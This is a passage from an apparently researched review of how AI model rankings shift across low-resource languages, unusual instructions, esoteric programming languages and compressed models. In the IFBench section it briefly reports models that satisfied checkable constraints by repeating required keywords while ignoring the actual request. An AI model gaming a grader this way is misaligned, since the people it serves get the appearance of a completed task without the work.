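Changing the language of a test often changes its content too. To separate these effects, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, compared machine translations of MMLU with tests written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They ran 29 models, from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on seven pairs of tests, each made up of a native test and MMLU in the same language.

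| Native test | Questions | Tau with translated MMLU (95% interval) | Shared models in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and licensing exams (Skolprov) | 545 | 0.89 (0.78–0.96) | 5 |
| Estonian school exams | 1,614 | 0.88 (0.78–0.96) | 5 |
| Lithuanian part of INCLUDE | 534 | 0.87 (0.79–0.93) | 5 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 3,600 | 0.85 (0.76–0.92) | 4 |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 668 | 0.82 (0.73–0.90) | 3 |
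| Estonian part of INCLUDE | 224 | 0.72 (0.58–0.83) | 3 |
| Facts about Sweden (SwedishFacts) | 1,292 | 0.51 (0.25–0.74) | 3 |

Large models know Swedish well, yet about 5% of model pairs change order between the Swedish translation of MMLU and Skolprov, and about 25% between the translation and SwedishFacts. All three tests are in Swedish, so their content, or something that goes with it, must affect the order. Rankings on translated MMLU were stable across languages, with a tau of 0.91 to 0.94.

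High agreement could simply mean that large models beat small ones on everything. The researchers checked whether the translated score helped to predict the native one after allowing for model size and reading comprehension in the language. The translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models for Skolprov, but added nothing statistically significant for SwedishFacts.

The obvious explanation for the reordering on SwedishFacts is that it asks about obscure facts, but some of the reordering may come from its format. SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven native tests without multiple-choice answers. The Danish citizenship tests are multiple choice, and their tau is 0.82 even though about 95% of their questions depend on local culture. Format probably caused some of the reordering on NQ-Open in the fine-tuning experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Thellmann and colleagues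 say that their design cannot separate the two causes. An open-ended test of ordinary school knowledge in Swedish would help to separate them.

*MTEB-BR* (2026) makes a similar comparison for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a search engine can match them. It ranks them on Brazilian Portuguese, another language with plenty of text. For 55 models, the rank correlation with the main multilingual leaderboard was 0.75, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.89. If the scores were normally distributed, about 22% of pairs would change order. Some of the disagreement arises because the Brazilian benchmark deliberately leaves out translated search tasks, and language probably explains some of it too. The model e5-mistral-7b-instruct, built on a base model trained on little Portuguese, ranked 26th on the multilingual leaderboard and 48th on the Brazilian one.

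### Specialised models in Uganda and the Basque Country

The clearest reversals in ranking occur when a developer trains a model for particular languages. *Sunflower* (2025) compares models trained for African languages with four general models at translating 14 languages, mostly from Uganda, into English. It reports BLEU scores, which measure the overlap of short word sequences with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

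On Kinyarwanda, where the general models did best, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Sunflower-32B by 35.8 to 32.4. Sunflower-32B won on 12 of the other 13 languages, and on Lugbara it scored more than three times as high (19.4 against 5.8). Someone choosing between them by Kinyarwanda scores would have picked the worse model for almost every other language.

The ranking of the general models was more stable. On Kinyarwanda, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, followed by GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek. The average tau between this ranking and those on the other 13 languages was 0.72, with 11 of 78 pairs reversed. Four models are too few for a precise estimate, and several reversals are tiny differences between very low scores, such as DeepSeek's 5.64 and Grok 3's 5.60 in Bari. But Grok 3 led GPT-4o by 3.6 points in Lango and trailed it by 4.0 in Lugwere. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best general model on 12 of the 14 languages,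 so a user without a specialised model could have relied on the Kinyarwanda ranking to find the best one, but not to choose between GPT-4o and Grok 3.

Training a model for one language can also weaken it in others. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark scores with human votes on answers in Basque. Average scores on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the votes, and the correlation was particularly strong for tests written in Basque rather than translated into it. On average, English benchmarks had a positive but statistically insignificant correlation with the votes, and Spanish benchmarks had none. Some individual English and Spanish tests had large negative correlations, so models that scored higher on them tended to rank lower in the Basque votes. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between Basque and the other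 languages.

### User votes by language

LMArena, now called Arena, collects votes in many languages, so its data can show whether users of each language prefer the same models. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They ranked the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, then to those from each language and language family with at least 50 votes. The top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the language-family rankings. Grok 4, third overall, came last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

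They conclude that the global ranking hides groups of users with opposite preferences. Part of their evidence is that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, with each vote for model A over model B matched by one for B over A. But the same share would cancel if all users had the same preferences and the better model won 64% of the time, because the 36% of votes it lost would cancel an equal number of its wins.

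The rankings by language fit their own votes much better than the global ranking does, but a small group of votes is easy to fit. Fifty votes among 52 models give each model about two comparisons, and a model that happens to lose both gets an extremely low score. The researchers also tested each ranking on the same votes they used to fit it. Random groups of votes produced much less extreme scores, which answers part of this objection if those groups were equally small. Grok 4's fall is especially doubtful because the model was released later than all but two of the others and may have had few votes in any one family. A better test would fit each ranking on half of a language's votes and predict the other half.

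### Judges that change places

The ranking of AI judges can also change from one language to another. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six models score the work of coding agents on 55 software tasks, using judging instructions in eight languages. On a scale of 100, GPT-4o's average score was 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. Seven of the 15 pairs of judges had a statistically significant reversal between at least two languages. Across pairs of languages, the average tau between the rankings of the judges was 0.65.

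These reversals are large, and they involve two of the most common languages in training data. But the judges are ranked by how many points they award, so the reversals reflect how generous the judges were. They don't show that GPT-4o judges better than GPT-5.4 in English, or worse in Spanish.

To remove the effect, Mahmood and colleagues estimate how far each judge departs from its usual level in each language. They take a judge's average score in a language, subtract the judge's average over all languages and the language's average over all judges, then add back the overall average. Suppose judge A gives 80 in English and 50 in Spanish, while judge B gives 60 in both. A's departure in English is 80 − 65 − 70 + 62.5 = 7.5 points. Subtracting each departure from the corresponding score leaves A five points above B in both languages.

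The correction gives the judges the same order in every language by construction, so a higher tau afterwards doesn't prove that the new order is right. The researchers tested the correction on a second dataset with known human preferences, using five judges and seven languages. The judges' combined verdict matched the human choice 68.7% of the time before the correction and 76.6% after. At least some of the differences between languages were therefore errors in judging.

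A bias shared by all the judges is less likely to distort rankings. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) finds that judges from several model families tend to score Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic answers high and English, French, Spanish and Italian ones low. If a judge adds five points to every Hindi answer, the order of the models in Hindi stays the same, although their Hindi scores are too high relative to their English ones. The order changes only if the judge inflates some models' Hindi scores more than others'.

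Model rankings can change between languages even when the judged texts are closely matched. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), AI judges ranked six models in Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and English. The rankings for grammar and fluency were fairly stable across languages, with a Kendall's tau usually of at least 0.5. For coherence, 5 of the 15 pairs of models switched order between Estonian and English, a tau of 0.33. The researchers attribute this to the judging, because the texts covered the same subject matter and were generated the same way in every language. A tester would need Estonian speakers to mark a sample of the answers before concluding that a different ranking in Estonian reflects the models rather than the judge.

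## Unusual instructions and rarely used programming languages

A request can be rare in form even if its subject is common. Many people ask chatbots for a tiramisu recipe, but few ask for one in which no word appears twice. Similarly, adding two numbers is a routine programming exercise, but requests to do it in an obscure language are rare. In this section, rare inputs are instructions and programming languages that seldom appear in training data.

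On unusual inputs, models' scores may fall, the gaps between them may change, or their order may change. Suppose model A scores 90% and model B 80% on ordinary requests. If they score 50% and 40% on unusual ones, both have fallen by the same amount. If they score 70% and 20%, the gap widens from 10 points to 50, but A still leads. The ranking reverses only if B overtakes A, for example with 40% for A and 50% for B. Papers that introduce a difficult benchmark usually emphasise the fall in scores, which doesn't help readers choose between A and B.

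### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts based on 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check without human judgment. A prompt may set a minimum length, forbid commas, require a keyword three times, or restrict the whole answer to lower-case letters. Under the strict score, a response passes only if it satisfies every instruction in the prompt. A looser score ignores bold type and an opening or closing line, so a model doesn't fail for starting with a pleasantry. GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the strict measure and 79.3% on the loose one.

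A program that grades a test can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and developers began to train models on the kinds of instructions in IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) cites the technical report for Nemotron-4 340B, whose developers generated training data by combining requests with constraints from IFEval's list. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

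Pyatkin and colleagues then built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 constraints absent from IFEval. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The team concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval, but the low scores alone are weak evidence for this because they deliberately included difficult constraints.

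Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained a model on 29 further constraints plus between 5 and 25 of the IFEval ones. Including all 25 gave the best IFEval score, but the number of IFEval constraints made less difference to the IFBench score. Models also did worse when the values in an instruction fell outside the range they had practiced. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences handled limits of 1 to 20 less well than a model trained on limits of 1 to 20.

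The order of models also changed. The next table gives scores for six models after reinforcement learning on checkable instructions. Three started as base models and three as versions already tuned for chat. (The tuned version of Llama 3.1 is Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI.)

| Family | IFEval, from base | IFEval, from tuned | IFBench, from base | IFBench, from tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
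| Llama 3.1 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

In every family, the model that started from the tuned version does better on IFEval and worse on IFBench than the model trained from base. Of the 15 pairs among the six models, 8 change order, 6 keep it and 1 ties on IFBench, which gives a tau of −0.13. In the two clearest reversals, the Llama model that started from the tuned version beats the Llama and Qwen2.5 models trained from base on IFEval and loses to both on IFBench, each time by more than two standard errors. A likely reason is that the models trained from base used a prompt format that encouraged them to reason before answering.

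Ranking higher on IFBench did not make a model more useful. The Qwen2.5 model trained from base scored 15.3% on GSM8K, a school maths test, partly because it had no general chat training. Pyatkin and colleagues also found models that satisfied the constraints but ignored the request. Asked about a flower shop's profits, one model repeated the required keywords over and over.

### The same two tests on models as released

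Models released for general use ranked in much the same order on both tests. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of translation instructions, lists IFEval and IFBench scores for 15 models, ranging from Qwen3.5 0.8B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 15 score lower on IFBench, with an average of 38.2% compared with 83.0% on IFEval, but only 9 of the 105 pairs of models change order, for a tau of 0.82. None of these nine pairs differs by more than two standard errors on both tests, assuming the models' errors are independent.

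The gaps between some models changed much more than their order did. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Gemma 4 31B by 3.1 points on IFEval (96.3% to 93.2%) and by 22.7 points on IFBench (71.3% to 48.7%). A buyer who saw only the IFEval scores would correctly choose Gemini as the better model, but might think Gemma, which is cheaper, was nearly as good.

These 15 models keep their order better than the six in the training experiment partly because their abilities vary much more widely. This effect, called range restriction, also appears in Sun and colleagues' translation test, where the rank correlation with IFEval is about 0.92 for all 15 models but 0.67 among the leading ones. IFBench had also been public for months by 2026, so some developers may have prepared for it as they had for IFEval.

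### Instructions that contradict training

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions that conflict with what models have learned, whereas the constraints in IFBench are only unfamiliar. Human annotators who write example answers for training usually aim for correct, tidy, well-organised text, so the benchmark asks for deliberate spelling mistakes, wrong answers to easy questions, code without comments, and ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks. Some questions contain a trap. One asks how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days if one makes 36 a day and the other 40, and offers the options 1,516 to 1,519. The answer is 1,520, so a model should point out that no option is right.

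The benchmark has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese, and AI judges mark the answers. The paper compares the ranks of 15 models on these questions with their ranks on IFEval. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed near the top, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct fell from fifth on IFEval to last. The Qwen model's performance varied by question type. Among the 22 models in the full English results, it came third at leaving comments out of code (85%), but it gave deliberately wrong answers as instructed only 22% of the time.

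Reasoning before answering raised scores substantially. The thinking version of the same Qwen model scored 54% in English and 71% in Chinese, compared with 40% and 43% for the Instruct version. The researchers suggest that reasoning gives a model a chance to detect that its usual response would break the instruction.

In English, Claude 4 Opus scored 67% overall and gpt-oss-120b scored 65%, but they did well on different tasks. gpt-oss-120b led by 66% to 30% on the trap questions, while Claude led by 90% to 33% on requests for deliberately wrong answers. Both gaps are more than three standard errors. "Unusual instructions", like "low-resource languages", is therefore too broad a category for one ranking. A company that needs a model to challenge faulty questions would choose a different model from a company that needs plausible wrong answers for a quiz.

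### One section or the whole document

The ranking of more recent models changes when the constraints apply to a different amount of text. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark in which a model writes a document from an outline and each section has its own constraints. One section might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. For comparison, the benchmark includes tasks without an outline, where every constraint applies to the whole text, as in IFEval and IFBench. A model's score is the weighted share of constraints it met.

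| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Eleven of the 36 model pairs change order, and tau is about 0.3. GPT-5.5 drops from first to fifth, though its lead over Kimi K3 on section tasks is within the margin of error. Other reversals are clear. GLM-5.3 leads GPT-5 nano by 27 points on section tasks but trails it by 11 on whole-text tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol similarly changes places with Qwen3.8.

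The number of constraints may explain much of GPT-5 nano's rise. Its score on short documents falls from 0.71 to 0.47 as the sections get more constraints, and the whole-text tasks have far fewer in total. According to Goldstein and colleagues, the number of constraints does not explain why the large closed models do worse on whole texts. Their AI judge agreed only moderately with human markers (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect), so small differences deserve little weight. The benchmark shows that a ranking can depend on a detail that IFEval and IFBench never vary, but it does not establish which of the two formats users request less often.

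### Eighty easy programs in five difficult languages

Programming allows a cleaner comparison because the same problem can be solved in a common language and in a rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 problems in each of five esoteric languages, which their inventors designed as curiosities. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change them. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer can read in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda has functions but no variables, and a Shakespeare program looks like a play script.

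Sharma and Chopra estimated how much training data exists for each language by counting the GitHub projects tagged with its name. Python had 684,596, Brainfuck 2,028 and Shakespeare 11, so the esoteric languages had about 340 to over 60,000 times fewer projects than Python. The 80 problems range from adding two integers to classic algorithms. A program counts as correct only if it passes all six tests for its problem.

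The researchers tried five ways of prompting five models. The simplest gave the model the language's documentation and the problem. Another added three solved examples. The remaining three let the model revise its program up to five times using feedback from running it, with or without a second model that criticised or planned the work.

GPT-5.4 had the best result in an esoteric language, solving 9 of 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 with feedback from running the program. In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and leading models typically score 85% to 95% on well-known Python benchmarks. In the esoteric languages, models solved only problems from the easiest 20, and they solved none in Whitespace. Adding three solved examples raised the average score by 0.8 points.

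The problems were the same as in Python, so the lower scores come from the languages. Lack of training data may explain them, but these languages are also awkward by design. A task that takes one line of Python can require thousands of Brainfuck symbols, and even a person with plenty of practice would find it harder in Brainfuck. The comparison with Python therefore can't show how much each cause lowers the scores.

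### Why scores near zero cannot show a reversal

With only the documentation, o4-mini solved 8 of the 400 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 7, GPT-5.4 solved 6, Kimi K2.5 solved 3 and Qwen3-235B solved 2. A count of 7 has a standard error of about 2.6, so the top three are indistinguishable. Even the difference between 8 and 2 is slightly less than two standard errors. The test is so hard that the scores are all close to zero (a floor effect), and chance largely determines their order.

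Suppose one model can solve 2% of problems in some language and another can solve 1%. On a test of 80 problems, the better model would solve 1.6 on average and the other 0.8. If their results are independent, they would tie about 25% of the time and the worse model would score higher about 19% of the time, so the better model would fail to lead in about 44% of tests. With true rates of 60% and 30%, which have the same ratio, the better model would almost always lead.

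The Python scores have the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B each missed one. Neither test gives a clear order, so the results show a very large fall in scores but not whether the ranking changed.

Feedback from running the programs raised some models' scores slightly from near zero. GPT-5.4 then solved 17 of the 400 tasks, o4-mini 13, Gemini 11, Qwen 4 and Kimi 1. These differences are large enough to rank GPT-5.4 and o4-mini above Qwen and Kimi, but too small to rank the top three models against each other or Gemini against Qwen. Sharma and Chopra likewise note that the benchmark can currently distinguish models only on the easy problems in three of the languages.

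### What changed when models could use tools

A few months later, the gap had almost closed for the strongest model. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested six coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent could edit files and run programs without limit, and could submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 had solved at most 9 of 80 problems in any language in the earlier study, but now solved 319 of 320 across the four languages.

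The table compares each agent's average score across the four languages with its scores on three ordinary coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified uses bugs reported in real Python projects, Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses command-line tasks, and LiveCodeBench uses programming puzzles.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | LiveCodeBench | Esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2 | 75.1 | 84.1 | 99.7 |
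| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 65.4 | 84.7 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 59.1 | 82.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 60.0 | 81.5 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 41.8 | 41.2 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 50.8 | 83.9 | 11.3 |

The most obvious difference is that the best and worst agents are 88.4 points apart on the esoteric languages but 6.6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The esoteric-language ranking has a tau of 0.33 with the ranking on SWE-bench Verified, 0.73 with Terminal-Bench and 0.47 with LiveCodeBench, an average of 0.51. The rankings on the three ordinary benchmarks are no more similar to one another, with an average tau of 0.47. Six agents are too few for precise estimates, but these scores give no sign that switching to rare languages changes the ranking more than switching between ordinary benchmarks does.

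The ranking of one pair of models does seem to reverse. Kimi K2.5 beats Claude Haiku 4.5 on all three ordinary benchmarks, including by 43 points on LiveCodeBench, but loses to it by 13 points on the esoteric languages. Almost all of that deficit comes from Whitespace, where Haiku scored 81% and Kimi 31%. Both scored close to zero on Brainfuck and Befunge-98, at 5% or 6%. The two agents also ran in different software, so the model may not be the only cause.

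The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code, a technique called metaprogramming, instead of writing the Brainfuck directly. Opus's handwritten 1,884-character Brainfuck program for adding two integers failed. Opus then wrote a Python generator that produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell instead of keeping track of its position.

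Sharma and colleagues prohibited this to find out how much it mattered. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29 and Opus from 64 to 27. Changing the rules about tools therefore cut GPT-5.4's lead from 15 problems to 2, but the order stayed the same.

Weaker agents did not benefit from a written description of the technique, but a small library of Python helper code, without any solved problems, helped some of them substantially. With it, Sonnet went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, while Haiku only went from 4 to 7. Sonnet with the library matched Opus without it, so part of the original gap came from unequal preparation.

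### Six common languages

*Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models on six widely used languages: Java, Python, Go, C++, JavaScript and C#. Each model had to restore a logging statement that had been removed from a function. Logging statements make a program record what it is doing so that developers can trace faults. The composite score is based first on whether the statement is in the right position, then on whether it has the right logging tool, severity level, message and variables.

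Average scores ranged from 0.38 in JavaScript to 0.56 in Java. The models' ranking was much more stable, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.91 between languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second in all six languages. Models in the middle changed rank. GPT-5.4 was third in Python and fifth in Java, while GLM-5 was third in C++ and fifth in Python. About 8% of model pairs changed order between two languages.

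Individual models scored between 0.29 and 0.78, far enough from the minimum and maximum that the test could have revealed a change in the top two places. There was no change because the two leaders were far enough ahead to keep their places when scores shifted. In Java, Gemini led Claude by 0.19, and Claude led the next model by about 0.04. In Python, by contrast, the four models below Claude were within about 0.06 of one another.

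In the main test, where the missing line came from finished code, the same two models came first and second in every language. Zhong and colleagues also tested the models on 744 cases in which a developer had added a logging statement to existing code, giving them the function as it was before the change. Average scores fell, and those two models no longer came first and second in every language. Small samples may account for some of this, since only 23 of the cases were in C++ and 34 in C#. But these cases are closer to what a developer would ask a model to do, so a team choosing a model for this work should not rely on the top two from the main test.

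## Compressed models with unchanged averages

Models from different developers differ in training data, size and design, so it is hard to tell which difference changed their ranking on rare inputs. Compression makes the cause easier to identify, because an engineer can make a smaller copy of a finished model and test both on the same inputs. If their average scores match but the copy does worse on rare inputs, compression is the likely cause.

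The comparison also matters to people who run models on their own computers. As Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) point out in *Saying, Not Knowing*, developers publish scores for full-precision models, but Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally, downloads compressed versions of several of them by default.

### Removing weights or rounding them

Pruning sets some of a network's weights (the numbers that multiply its inputs) to zero, usually those that a simple rule rates as unimportant. Quantization keeps all the weights but rounds them, so that each takes up fewer bits than the usual 16. In the simplest scheme, which Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) describe in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, every weight in a group becomes a multiple of a step s. With N bits per weight,

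s = (largest weight in the group) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

where "largest" ignores the sign. If the largest weight is 0.7, the step is about 0.006 with 8 bits, 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.7 with 2 bits. A weight of 0.26 therefore becomes about 0.26, 0.3 or 0. Practical methods choose the steps more carefully, but the errors still grow quickly below 4 bits.

### What pruned image classifiers lost

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) started this line of research with *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. They trained 30 networks for each level of pruning, because a single pair of networks might differ by chance. The table gives their results on 50,000 ImageNet test images.

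| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

A class counts as affected if its accuracy, relative to the network's overall accuracy, changed significantly at the 5% level. About 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass that test by chance, so the counts for 30% pruning and 16-bit weights mean little. The effect is clear at 70% pruning, where overall accuracy fell by 1.7 points but 372 classes did significantly better or worse than that. The losses were larger on average than the gains.

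The last column counts the affected images, those whose most common label among the 30 compressed networks differed from the most common label among the 30 unpruned ones. Unpruned networks were right on only about 40% of the images affected by 90% pruning. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression harms the "long-tail of less frequent instances", but they give clearer evidence that the affected images were difficult. They asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images. These people found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They also judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others.

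Many of these images may also be unstable under any change to the network. Using 16-bit weights lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points but changed the predicted labels of 2,019 images, about two-fifths as many as 90% pruning did. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) found that networks repeatedly learned and forgot certain examples during ordinary training, and that networks of different designs tended to forget the same ones.

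### Answers that flip while the score stays level

Language models show a similar instability. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with quantized copies on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

The flips nearly cancel because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so compression changes those more often. On MMLU, the gap in probability between the two best options averaged 0.76 when the largest Llama model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If the model had been right on 60% of the questions, and half of the changed wrong answers became right, it would lose 3.0 points and gain 2.6. Its score would fall by only 0.4 points, although 5.6% of its answers had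 flipped.

*BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that answers questions about pictures. The model's 4-bit version flipped 265 of 9,000 answers with almost no change in accuracy. Some flips would occur without compression, since restarting the software or changing the batch size can also alter answers. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work that counts only the flips beyond these.

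Dutta and colleagues did not sort questions by rarity, so finding out whether rare inputs lose more requires other tests.

### Languages with less text

Marchisio and colleagues quantized Command R+, a 103-billion-parameter model from Cohere. At 4 bits with a simple choice of quantization steps, its scores fell by an average of 0.7% in five European languages and 1.9% in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The amount of web text in each language accounted for 24% of the variation in losses at 8 bits and 63% at 4 bits, though nine languages are few for such a fit. A finer choice of steps reduced the average 4-bit losses to 0.4% in the European languages and 0.7% in the other four. One 8-bit version of a smaller Command model improved slightly.

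Native speakers compared answers to 150 difficult prompts. Their ratings for Japanese fell by 16.0%, which the paper contrasts with a 1.7% drop on automatic tests, but the two percentages measure different things. By the paper's formula for AI judges, a 16% drop means that the compressed model won about 42% of comparisons instead of 50%, with a standard error of about 4 points. The ratings fell by 16.6% in French but only 4.6% in Korean, so they do not suggest a larger loss for languages with less text.

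All these languages have plenty of text compared with Malayalam or Zulu. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) tested five models on 55 languages. The next table shows how well Qwen3-8B translated from English into six of them. The scores come from COMET, a model that predicts human ratings of translations. The quantized versions are in GGUF, a common format for running models at home.

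| Language | 16 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 85.7 | 85.6 | 83.7 |
| French | 80.8 | 80.6 | 79.2 |
| Polish | 78.6 | 78.2 | 72.5 |
| Bengali | 76.1 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Malayalam | 57.9 | 56.4 | 40.6 |
| Zulu | 42.0 | 40.6 | 37.7 |

COMET scores are not strictly comparable between languages, but a drop of 16 or 17 points is clearly more serious than a drop of 2. Zulu, which Qwen3 does not officially support, lost little at 2 bits because its score was already low.

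Large models quantized to 4 bits barely show the effect. Llama-3.3-70B in the same format lost at most half a point in any of the six languages. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) likewise found no disproportionate loss for that model.

Pruning can produce much larger differences. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B with half its weights removed by a method called Wanda. When the model had to write its own answers, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

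Two compressed copies of one model can also score about the same on common languages but differ on rarer ones. Marie and Fujita quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with several methods, including bitsandbytes and AutoRound. The bitsandbytes and AutoRound copies scored within 0.1 points of each other when translating Japanese and French into English, but the bitsandbytes copy scored 3.5 points higher on Bengali and 5.0 points lower on Malayalam. This pattern may not repeat, because each score comes from a single run and a GGUF copy did worse on Bengali at 4 bits than at 2.

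### Rare words

Singh and colleagues asked 27 compressed models to define 429 rare English words, and gave 11 of the models 100 common words as a control. The next table covers the seven models with fewer than 2 billion parameters that had a version at about 2.6 bits per weight. The last two columns give each model's change relative to its starting score.

| Model | Rare words defined, 16 bits | Rare words defined, 2.6 bits | Change, rare words | Change, common words |
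|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87% | 29% | −67% | −37% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 84% | 48% | −44% | −12% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 32% | −61% | −30% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 72% | 37% | −49% | −8% |
| LFM2-1.2B | 72% | 51% | −30% | −13% |
| LFM2-700M | 69% | 40% | −42% | +4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% | 54% | −20% | – |

Compression reduced performance more on rare words than on common words in every model, though the difference was not statistically significant for LFM2-1.2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Compressed Granite still wrote fluent sentences when asked to use the rare words. It wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe", although before compression it had correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song.

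The order of the models nearly reversed. Of the 21 pairs, 16 changed order, 4 kept it and 1 was tied at 16 bits (Kendall's tau = −0.57). Several of the original gaps were tiny, but Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from first to last by a wide margin. Someone who chose it for its full-precision score and then ran the smallest version would have picked the worst of the seven for rare words.

Perplexity, the usual check on a compressed model, measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, and it would not have been enough to predict the loss of rare definitions. It rose by similar amounts in Granite-4.0-H-1B (48%) and the larger Qwen2.5-7B (45%), but Granite lost 43.6% of its rare definitions and Qwen lost 3.6%. Most models above about 3 billion parameters kept most of their definitions even at 2.6 bits, and no model with at least 1 billion parameters showed a significant loss in its standard 4-bit version.

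### Obscure facts and a contrary result

The strongest evidence against the idea that compression disproportionately harms accuracy on rare inputs comes from *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026). The study applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and tested them on PopQA, a dataset of questions about people, places and works of differing popularity. Under almost every method, accuracy fell by a larger proportion on popular facts than on obscure ones. After mild pruning that removed 5% of its layers, a Llama model missed about 40% of the popular questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 19% of the obscure ones. The pattern was less consistent on a second dataset.

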